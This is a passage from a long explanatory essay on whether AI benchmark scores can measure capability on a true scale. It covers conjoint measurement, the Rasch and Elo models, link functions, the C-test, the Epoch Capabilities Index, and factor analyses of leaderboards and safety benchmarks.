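| Model | Hard questions | Medium questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 14% | 38% |
| Middling | 12% | 31% | 62% |
| Strong | 27% | 55% | 82% |

The models rank in the same order on every kind of question, and the questions rank in the same order for every model. The theory requires this consistency, but consistent rankings establish only an order. The double cancellation test can provide evidence about the size of the gaps between ranks.

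The weak model does better on medium questions (14%) than the middling model does on hard ones (12%). Moving from hard to medium questions therefore more than makes up for the gap in ability between those two models. In the same way, moving from medium to easy questions more than makes up for the gap between the middling and strong models, since 62% is more than 55%. If ability and easiness add up, both moves together must make up for the whole gap between weak and strong:

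weak + medium ≥ middling + hard
middling + easy ≥ strong + medium
so weak + easy ≥ strong + hard.

"Middling" and "medium" appear on both sides and cancel, which gives the test its name. The table passes because the weak model's 38% on easy questions is higher than the strong model's 27% on hard ones. If the weak model had scored 20% on easy questions, every ranking of models and questions would be the same, but the table would fail the test. No choice of *M* could make it pass, because an increasing function never changes which of two percentages is larger.

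Narens and Luce give a set of axioms that guarantees an additive scale. The axioms include a version of double cancellation for exact ties and a requirement that, for any shortfall in ability, there is a question easy enough to balance it exactly. When the axioms hold, any two additive scales differ only in their zero and unit, so ability has an interval scale.

A finite benchmark cannot supply an exact balance for every shortfall, and its results fit more than one scale of ability. The order of the nine percentages in the table fits abilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, but also 0, 1 and 3, so the gap between the top two abilities could be half or twice the gap between the bottom two. More models and more levels of difficulty would narrow this range. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when a finite set of comparisons fixes the scale completely.

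The theory also allows ability to be measured on either an additive or a multiplicative scale, and the choice affects claims about progress. Wherever a sum fits the data, a product fits equally well, because one can replace each number on the additive scale with its exponential. Narens and Luce note that physicists usually write the product and psychologists the sum. Abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the additive scale become 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the multiplicative one, so steady progress on the first is exponential growth on the second. Test results cannot be used to choose between the scales, because they can show only that the same increase in difficulty would cancel out the gain from the first ability to the second and the gain from the second to the third.

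### Michell's charge and the replies

The psychologist Joel Michell has long argued that his own field never did this work. His *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997) distinguished the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building procedures to estimate how much of it someone has. It argued that psychologists had adopted a special definition of measurement that drew attention away from the scientific task. *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000) called this a pathology of science, because the field had accepted the hypothesis that psychological attributes are quantitative without seriously testing it, and had then ignored the omission. Michell's *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) added that psychometricians, the specialists in mental measurement, hardly recognise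 that the hypothesis exists.

An attribute can have an order without having amounts. Military ranks run from captain to major to colonel, but there is no fact about whether the second promotion is larger than the first. A later paper, *Thorndike's Credo*, calls the belief that all ordered attributes are quantitative "the psychometrician's fallacy".

Borsboom and Mellenbergh, in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accepted that Michell's charge was relevant to classical test theory. They considered it largely irrelevant to item response theory, which calculates the chance of a correct answer from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Item response theory uses probabilities to account for measurement error, which the axioms of conjoint measurement leave out. Michell answered that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models, and a testable model is little help if researchers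 don't test it.

*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* objects that no psychological attribute could ever count as measurable by Michell's standard. No real behaviour depends on exactly one trait, so with enough data an exact test of the cancellation conditions will always fail. This is a good argument against demanding a perfect fit, but researchers still need to find out how large the violations are, as they would for a physical instrument.

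### The Rasch model, Elo and Bradley–Terry

To run such a test on real answers, one needs a model that allows for luck. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest one in 1960. Suppose each test-taker has a strength *A* and each question a resistance *D*, and the odds of a correct answer are *A*/*D*. A taker with strength 6 who meets a question with resistance 2 has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. In general,

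*P* = *A*/(*A* + *D*) = 1/(1 + *D*/*A*).

Now write θ for the natural logarithm of *A* and *b* for that of *D*. Then *D*/*A* = exp(*b* − θ), and

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(*b* − θ)).

This is the Rasch model, which can also be written ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = θ − *b*, so the log-odds of success are ability (θ) plus easiness (−*b*). Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) concluded in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that the model is conjoint measurement with chance added.

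A benchmark that fits the Rasch model can be treated as a tournament between AI models and questions. If a second player replaces the question, the formula *A*/(*A* + *D*) becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that one contestant beats another. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve with different units. A player rated *R* who meets one rated *R*′ has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^((*R*′ − *R*)/400)), and setting θ = *R* × ln(10)/400 turns this into Rasch's formula. One unit of θ is about 174 Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

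*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula without starting from odds. It assumes instead that a model's total score contains all the information its answers give about its ability, which is also an assumption behind the common practice of reporting only an average score.

The proof compares two answer sheets that differ only on questions *j* and *k*. The model gets *j* right and *k* wrong on one sheet and does the reverse on the other, so the total scores are equal. If the total score contains all the information the answers give about ability, the relative probability of the two sheets cannot depend on ability. When answers are independent at a given level of ability, that relative probability is the odds of success on *j* divided by the odds on *k*. This ratio must therefore be the same for every model, so the log-odds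 on each question equal some function *g* of ability minus a constant for the question. Renaming *g* as "ability" gives the Rasch model.

The proof identifies the scale on which log-odds add, but it gives no further reason to think that this scale measures the amount of ability.

### Why ability has a unit in this model

Consider two models that are one unit of θ apart, on three questions of different difficulty.

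| | Easy (*b* = −1) | Medium (*b* = 0) | Hard (*b* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with θ = 0 | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Model with θ = 1 | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| Gain in percentage points | 15 | 23 | 15 |
| Odds of success multiplied by | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

One unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer on every question, although the gain in percentage points varies by question. Two benchmarks that both fit the model, one easy and one hard, would therefore give the same distance between two AI systems. Rasch called this property specific objectivity.

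Perline and colleagues tested whether real answers behave this way, using two sets of data. The first covered 490 released American prisoners and the nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether they had finished school, that the parole board used to predict success on parole. The second came from a test taken by 1,094 Danish military recruits, and Rasch himself considered these data a satisfactory fit to his model. For each set, the researchers grouped people by total score, worked out each group's success rate on each item, and checked double cancellation in every three-by-three block of the resulting table.

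| | Parole data | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks that could be tested | 2,916 | 5,586 |
| Blocks that failed | 690 (24%) | 625 (11%) |
| Correlation between Rasch abilities and those from the best-fitting additive scale | 0.997 | 0.990 |

In a study of loudness, the comparable failure rates were between 0.2% and 2.6%, so neither data set came close to the best results in perception research. Several groups were small, so some failures must be due to chance, but Perline and colleagues could not calculate how many. The method also slightly favours the Rasch model, because grouping people by total score is justified only if that model is true.

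The high correlations show that the logistic curve was about as good as any other at making these data additive, but the data may still not have been additive. The parole data passed a standard overall test of fit, although six of the nine items changed in difficulty from one score group to another. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence that a scale has equal units.

### Unequal discrimination

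Questions often differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The usual way to account for this is to add a discrimination parameter *a* for each question, so that the log-odds of success become *a*(θ − *b*). Epoch AI's general index applies a formula of this kind to whole benchmarks, and METR applies one to software tasks, using the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty.

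With the extra term, one unit of θ no longer has the same effect on every question. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.65 on a question with a discrimination of 0.5, and by 7.39 on one with a discrimination of 2.

Even the order of difficulty can change from one model to another. Suppose both of these questions have *b* = 0. A model with θ = −1 solves the low-discrimination question 38% of the time and the other 12% of the time. For a model with θ = 1, the figures are 62% and 88%, so the question that was harder for the weaker model is easier for the stronger one. An additive scale for the success rates requires questions to rank the same way for every model, so no such scale can exist here. Ratios of gaps in θ are still meaningful, because a gain in θ that is twice another adds twice as much to the log-odds on every question, whatever its discrimination.

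### What the link function decides

All of this assumes a logistic curve, which is only one possible link function between ability and success. If every model solved all the questions below its level and none above it, the results would give only a ranking of models and questions. The distances between them are estimated from how gradually the probability of success falls as questions get harder, and the link function is an assumption about the shape of that decline.

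The next table converts scores of 27%, 50%, 88% and 99% on a single benchmark into ability under four curves. Each curve has its own unit, so only the ratios are comparable between rows.

| Link function | Step from 27% to 50% | Step from 50% to 88% | Second step ÷ first | Step from 88% to 99% ÷ step from 50% to 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Normal | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.9 | 0.98 |
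| Cauchy | 0.88 | 2.53 | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The logistic and normal curves nearly agree in the middle of the range. The Cauchy curve approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly, so the last few percentage points require very large gains in ability. It would suit models that still get some easy questions wrong. The complementary log-log curve is asymmetric and approaches 100% quickly.

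The choice of curve matters most near the ceiling. If a benchmark's best score went from 50% to 88% one year and to 99% the next, progress sped up if ability is measured with the logistic curve but slowed slightly if it is measured with the normal curve. The three scores are not enough to determine which curve is right.

More data could help distinguish the logistic curve from the normal curve. Perline and colleagues note that conjoint measurement allows either, because ability and easiness can be added together under both. But the same success rates cannot fit both curves exactly. In the earlier example, the weaker model solved 12% of the hard questions, 50% of the medium ones and 73% of the easy ones. If the stronger model solves 73% of the medium questions, the logistic curve predicts that it will solve 26.9% of the hard ones, and the normal curve predicts 28.7%. Detecting a difference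 that small takes several thousand questions of the same difficulty, far more than most benchmarks have.

### What can be recovered from the answers

Suppose a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability *P* = *F*(*a*(θ − *b*)). All questions share the basic curve *F*, which *b* shifts and *a* stretches for each question. How much the answers reveal depends on what the analyst assumes about *F*.

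| Assumption about the curves | What ideal data would recover |
|---|---|
| Known shape, equal discrimination (Rasch, Elo) | Intervals, with a unit that means the same on every question |
| Known shape, unequal discrimination | Intervals, but no unit common to all questions |
| Unknown but shared shape, with varied shifts and stretches | Intervals |
| Any rising curve for each question (Mokken scaling) | Order only |

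If the shape *F* is known, inverting it on each question gives *a*(θ − *b*), a straight line in θ. When the questions share an unknown shape, a wrong scale would bend their curves in different ways, and no shifting or stretching could make them match again. The exception is a set of questions that differ only in their shifts, which also fits the multiplicative version of the scale, where the questions differ only in their stretches.

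Mokken scaling doesn't require the questions' curves to share a shape. It requires only a single ability, θ, and a chance of success that never falls as ability rises. Any rescaling of θ that preserves order therefore fits equally well, provided every question's curve is redrawn to match. For example, abilities of 0, 1 and 2 could become 0, 1 and 10. Every model would keep its success rate on every question, and no curve would fall as ability rises, so no number of answers could distinguish the two scales. The psychometrician Frederic Lord discussed this freedom in a 1975 *Psychometrika* article on the ability scale.

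For AI, the important question is therefore whether the curve of score against ability has the same shape on different benchmarks, and there is reason to doubt it. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy (*b* = −3), half are hard (*b* = 3), and each follows the Rasch model. As a model's ability rises from −4 to −2, its score climbs from about 13% to 37%. An equal rise from −1 to 1 lifts the score only from 45% to 55%, because the model already gets most of the easy questions right and still gets most of the hard ones wrong. The benchmark's curve has a flat stretch in the middle that no logistic curve has, even though each question's curve is logistic.

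Common checks on benchmark questions help find mistakes, but they do not settle whether a scale of ability has real units. Truong and colleagues searched nine benchmarks for questions on which success went along with failure elsewhere, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. But good questions should pass this check under any statistical model in which a single ability raises the chance of success on every question, including Mokken's. Passing is therefore evidence that the scale puts ability in order, but not evidence about its intervals.

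### A unit of answering these questions

If a benchmark meets every condition for the Rasch model, its unit is a unit of success at answering its questions. Lewis's second step, from the thing measured to what people care about, still needs justification. On a mathematics benchmark, a model that solves 90% of the questions has nine times the odds of success of one that solves 50%, but few people would call it nine times as good at mathematics.

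Whether the same models' progress speeds up or slows down can also depend on the task. For example, three successive models might get a single step of work right 80%, 90% and 96% of the time. On one-step questions, the second gain in log-odds is 1.2 times the first. On tasks of 20 steps, where one mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent, their success rates are 1.2%, 12% and 44%, and the second gain is only 0.7 times the first. Both calculations use log-odds correctly, so someone who wants to know about research ability or the risk of a cyberattack has to show which kind of task is more like the one they care about.

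### Thermometers

Early thermometer makers had a similar problem, and the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists took more than a century to solve it. To find out whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, they needed a thermometer they already trusted. Setting 0 and 100 degrees at the freezing and boiling points of water did not settle the values in between. When a mercury thermometer shows 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer marked off the same way shows about 44, and one filled with water about 26. All three put temperatures in the same order, except for the water thermometer close to freezing, but they give different intervals between those temperatures.

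In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault ruled out bad types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by comparing thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This was strong evidence against mercury, but it did not prove that air thermometers were right, because they might all have shared the same distortion.

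William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature without relying on any particular substance. He set the ratio of two absolute temperatures equal to the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives out at the lower one. Thomson and James Joule used experiments on real gases to work out how far an air thermometer departs from this scale, and the corrections were small. Temperature got its unit from a theory that connected it to heat and work, which scientists could measure in other ways.

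### The C-test

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to derive a unit of AI ability from theory. The test is a new version of the C-test from the 1990s, in which a model sees the start of a sequence and has to give the next five terms. One rule might be "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each element", which gives H, H, L, B, B, C and so on.

The difficulty of a sequence does not depend on how many models solve it. It is the smallest value, over all the hints that lead a "reference" language model to the right continuation, of

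bits needed to state the hint + log₂(number of tokens used to work out the answer).

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A hint takes more bits the less probable its wording is under the reference model, given the sequence. The formula comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin's work on search. Trying possible rules in order of increasing difficulty takes at most about 2^difficulty steps, so each extra bit of difficulty doubles that limit. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to 50%.

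This method avoids a weakness of item response theory, in which the link function sets the spacing between questions. It uses a logistic curve only to locate the 50% point. It can also rate problems that no current model can solve.

Hernández-Orallo generated 151 sequences, and 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference. Twelve other models took the test. Difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79, which supports only the order of the difficulties.

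The evidence for a ratio scale comes from repeating the analysis with two more reference models. If bits have a true zero, abilities measured with different references should be proportional, as temperatures in kelvins and degrees Rankine are. They were nearly proportional, as straight lines fitted between the sets of abilities missed zero by at most 7 bits, which is within the margin of error. Judging by the midpoints of the ranges that Hernández-Orallo reports, GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is 1.8, 2.0 or 1.9 times that of Claude Haiku 4.5, depending on the reference model.

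Like Regnault's comparisons, this test could have exposed a bad scale, but passing it does not prove that the scale is good. If every reference model gave the square of the true difficulty, the results would still be proportional to each other. Two of the three reference models also belong to the same family. Each fitted curve also included extra data points that assumed certain success at zero bits, which may have helped the scales share a zero. Hernández-Orallo describes the result only as a check on whether a ratio scale is possible.

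The unit is not yet stable either. Abilities came out about 1.46 times as large with the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference, so a gain that doubles the search limit on the larger model's scale multiplies it by about 2.75 on Qwen3-8B's. The difficulties are also upper estimates, because someone may later find a hint that lowers them. Even with a perfect unit, the scale would measure only skill at continuing sequences, most of which draw on English and Western culture.

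Thomson's definition of temperature gained authority because laws connected temperature to quantities people could measure separately. Hernández-Orallo suggests looking for a comparable law by testing whether ability, measured in bits, increases linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train and run a model.

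## Statistical analysis of many benchmarks: one number for general capability

The C-test's difficulties come from a formula, so Hernández-Orallo could work them out before the other twelve models took the test. Most benchmarks have no such formula, so analysts have to estimate their difficulty from models' scores. Epoch AI does this for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number for general capability.

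### How Epoch AI builds the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the same logistic curve as in the Rasch model. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, its discrimination. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

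Ho and colleagues started from the simpler assumption that accuracy rises roughly linearly with capability, except where a benchmark is far too hard or easy for the model and the score stays at 0% or 100%. The logistic curve rounds off the two corners where the sloping line meets these limits. With a slope of 1, four successive gains of half a unit in capability raise a score from 50% to 62%, 73%, 82% and 88%, so the curve is nearly straight at first and then flattens.

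The assumption that scores follow a logistic curve determines which steps in capability count as equal, and the evidence for it is partly circular. Ho and colleagues point out that scores generally trace an S-shape when plotted against time or training compute. That supports the logistic curve only if capability rises steadily with time or compute, and people use the index to find out whether it does. Overlapping benchmarks provide a better check, because a scale that gives one benchmark the right curve by accident will usually distort the curves of easier and harder ones.

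The overlaps also let analysts compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose all slopes are 1. Model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark. Model Y scores 88% on that benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and model Z scores 88% on the hard one. The difference between 50% and 88% corresponds to 2 units, so Y is 2 units above X and Z is 2 above Y, which puts Z 4 above X. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would put Z only 1 unit above Y. The gap between old and new models therefore depends on slopes that the analyst has to estimate from other models' scores.

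A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by searching for the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

Apart from that penalty, many sets of values fit equally well. The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Capability therefore has an interval scale if the logistic curve is right. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense sentence puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

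The original data set had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing, even after Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer scores. The gaps are not random. Developers choose which results to publish, and a reply to Epoch's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that coverage of smaller models is "spottier" because leading models take priority. Ho and colleagues think the method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because those benchmarks have few high scores.

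The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any model's answers. Epoch AI says the public index now covers 41 benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch AI announced a move from the original fitting method to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

### What a point on the index means

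According to Epoch AI, a single ECI value is meaningless on its own, but differences between values are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, which amounts to a claim that ECI is an interval scale. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A different link function could change that fraction.

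Epoch also warns that other things people care about may not increase linearly with ECI. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. If that relationship holds, steady growth in the index means exponential growth in task length.

The link to time horizons is also the best evidence that the index captures more than performance on the benchmarks it is built from. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. They report an *R*² of 0.85, meaning the line accounted for 85% of the variation. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median *R*² was 0.62. However, newer models do better on both measures, so a good part of this agreement would appear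 between almost any two measures that improve over time.

### A benchmark as a sensor

The formula also implies that a benchmark measures capability well only over a limited range, just as a kitchen scale can't weigh a letter or a car. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an estimated capability of about 142 on the ECI. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists its scores as 78% on a set of mock school-contest problems and 19% on FrontierMath. The scores differ because the two benchmarks measure different ranges of capability.

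Suppose actual scores scatter around a benchmark's curve with a typical error *e*. To turn that into an error in capability, divide it by the steepness of the curve, which for a score *s* is α*s*(1 − *s*):

error in capability ≈ *e* / (α*s*(1 − *s*)).

The curve is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 0% and 100%, so the same scatter in scores corresponds to a much wider range of capability at the ends. The next table gives the width of the error bar on capability relative to its width at 50%. The middle column assumes the scatter is the same at every score. The last column assumes the scatter comes only from which questions happen to be on the test, so it shrinks near the ends.

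| Score | Same scatter everywhere | Luck of the questions only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% (or 20%) | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 95% (or 5%) | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 99% (or 1%) | 25 | 5.0 |

The middle column overstates the problem because no score can exceed 100%, while the last column understates it because scores also vary with wording, set-up and a model's particular strengths. By either estimate, a score of 95% measures capability much less precisely than a score of 50%.

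A developer with 1,000 questions to write has to choose between precision and range. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark has a steep curve and separates models of similar ability well, but only when their ability is near that difficulty. If the questions range from easy to hard, the curve is flatter, and the benchmark covers more models with less precision.

These error bars are calculated on the assumption that the link function is right. Near the ceiling, a different link function could shift the estimate by more than the width of the error bar.

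### The dominant dimension and what is left over

A single capability number makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* shows that they do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and some pairs may have as few as five models in common.

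Epoch cautions that a wide range of release dates pushes these figures up. Suppose two skills have nothing in common except that both improve every year. If the standard deviation in scores due to release date is twice the standard deviation among models of the same date, scores on the two skills will correlate at 0.8 across all the models, but at zero among models released in the same month.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Burnham used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score from the five most similar models.

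The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham ran the same analysis on random data of the same shape to judge the other components. The second was barely larger than chance would produce, and the rest looked like noise.

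A model scored higher on the second component if it did well at operating a computer and simulated office work, and lower if it did well at understanding video and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Burnham called it "Claudiness".

One dimension therefore accounts for much more of the variation than any other, but leaves about half unexplained. Filling in missing results with estimates from similar models probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because the estimates leave out whatever was peculiar to those results.

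The index reproduces the scores it was derived from reasonably well. Ho and colleagues report an average *R*² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at fixing real software bugs. On a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies train their models for different things.

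A single number fits the scores even less well when human results are included. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added groups of people to the data. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and are near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both. The lab estimated four abilities for each test-taker instead of one, which predicted held-out scores much better.

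The drawback of this improvement was that repeated runs found different sets of abilities until the lab added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten runs put some of the human groups in different places. The data are enough to reject a single scale for people and models together, but not to determine what should replace it.

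### Is the general factor just model size?

Large models do better than small ones at almost everything, so a number meant to measure general capability might actually measure model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, examines this possibility. It uses the scores of 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The questions range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm.

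Kearns's structured capabilities model has two layers. Model size, measured as the logarithm of the number of parameters, influences five latent capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. Each set of questions also has its own error term to account for quirks, such as an answer format that some models handle badly. Principal component analysis has no such term, so it includes the quirks in its measure of ability. Kearns also converted the scores to log-odds, with an allowance for guessing.

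The next table compares three versions. The fit measure, RMSEA, shows how far a model is from reproducing the correlations in the data. By convention, 0.10 is acceptable and 0.06 is excellent.

| Version | Share of common variation in the largest factors | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scores, size left out | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Log-odds, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Log-odds, size included (structured capabilities model) | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

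Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the plain version is a stand-in for model size. But that factor breaks up just as thoroughly in the version that uses log-odds without any information about model size, so the change of scale is a better explanation. The number of major abilities in these data depends on how the scores are scaled, which makes the abilities hard to use for finding the right scale. The factors may also correlate, so three large factors could still have something in common.

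Model size, measured by number of parameters, accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average rank correlation between sets of questions fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore left a good deal of the correlation unexplained.

The evidence for the structured model is mixed. Including size improves the model on a standard criterion that weighs fit against complexity, but makes the RMSEA slightly worse. Kearns also held out each set of questions in turn and used the weaker models' scores on it to predict the stronger models' scores. The structured model had a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47) and was more accurate on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64).

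### Six structures for the same leaderboard

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, took more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and analyzed their answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. They repeatedly sampled questions and compared six theories of how the answers are related. The table shows each theory's RMSEA and how well it predicts answers that were not used to fit it. The second figure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

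| Theory | RMSEA (lower is better) | Prediction (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through the benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

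Hardy and colleagues prefer a theory with a general ability plus unrelated benchmark-specific abilities. It did well on both RMSEA and predicting new answers. The theory with the lowest RMSEA predicted new answers poorly, which suggests that it had fitted noise in the data.

As a control, Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions between benchmarks at random, and flexible theories could still fit well. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark such as MMLU-Pro measures its own distinct ability. All six theories also underestimated how strongly results on questions from different benchmarks correlate, so the models' answers share patterns that none of the theories captures.

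Hardy and colleagues then divided the variation in scores by source. The benchmark accounted for 43%, mostly because some benchmarks are harder than others. The model's submitter accounted for about 9%, more than its architecture (4%) and type of training or tuning (2%) combined. They attribute the 9% to differences in data, computing power and training recipes that the leaderboard does not record.

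General ability rose with the logarithm of model size, and the slope was very stable across contributors (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect stability). A similar index for plain benchmark scores was 0.53, though Hardy and colleagues note that the two indices are not directly interchangeable. The stable slope is a step towards the kind of law that Hernández-Orallo hopes for, but it does not show that the relationship is a straight line. Skills also did not all rise together. Tuning associated with better instruction following was also associated with worse results on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, after accounting for general ability.

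Ranking models by general ability gave much the same order as the leaderboard (a rank correlation of 0.86), except at the very top. Of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1%, only one was also in the top 1% by general ability. This disagreement is a good reason not to make much of which model is first, though it does not prove that the new order is right, since both rankings are estimates.

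Both studies cover only open models from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, so it is unclear how far their results apply to today's leading models. Many of the thousands of entries are variants of a few base models, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

### Safety tests that partly measure reasoning

The same methods can show that a benchmark measures something other than its name suggests. In September 2026, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *BenchMIRT*, which analyses benchmarks question by question. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six on general reasoning and ten on safety. Each model could have several abilities, and each question had a difficulty and a separate discrimination for each ability.

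Ai2 did not tell the program which benchmarks were about safety. Two main dimensions emerged, and they matched safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks lined up with the dimension their developers had intended, but some did not:

- BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and researchers usually group it with safety tests. It lined up much more with reasoning. One question concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who is who before its prejudices can matter.
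- WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer system. In Ai2's scoring, not supplying the knowledge counts as success. Models that reasoned better got lower scores.
- WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that a model should not refuse. The harmful requests lined up more with safety and the harmless ones with reasoning, so the average blends the two.

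A model's "safety score" on BBQ could thus rise because the model has become better at reading. On WMDP, a more capable model could look less safe even if its willingness to help with harm has not changed.

Ai2 reports that the same two dimensions appeared every time it repeated the analysis. This shows that the procedure is stable, but people named the dimensions by looking at which benchmarks correlate with them. Each dimension's direction is also arbitrary, and in one of Ai2's charts a lower value on the safety dimension means a safer model.

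*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) had the same limit in its audit of HarmBench, one of these benchmarks, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. The correlations between questions ruled out a single clean factor, but the analysis could not determine what the additional dimensions were.

### Rating what each task demands

The methods so far infer abilities from differences between models. The ADeLe Team, whose main paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026, objects that the results depend on which models are in the sample. The analysis will miss an ability that every model has, such as writing grammatical English, or one that no model has, because neither produces differences in scores. One earlier study found three factors in language models and another found only one, which the team attributes to changing samples and narrow sets of benchmarks. The team also objects that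 the ECI's scale can shift whenever new models and benchmarks are added.

Its alternative, ADeLe (short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels"), starts by rating the tasks. Experts wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences. Each question gets a level for each demand based on what it requires, whether or not any model can answer it. The team then plots a model's success rate against the level of each demand, producing a profile of 18 curves much like those that Voudouris and colleagues propose.

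The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. The team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to test with those their questions demand. In nine of them, including sets of SAT and LSAT questions, it found no overlap.

The main evidence for ADeLe is how well its profiles of 15 models, from OpenAI's Babbage-002 to o1, predict which questions each model will get right. The measure is again the chance that a question the model solved gets a higher prediction than one it failed. It averaged 0.82 (range 0.78 to 0.88) for new questions from familiar tasks and 0.80 (range 0.73 to 0.85) for tasks the predictor had never seen. The small drop is impressive because most methods for predicting test results are weakest on unfamiliar tasks.

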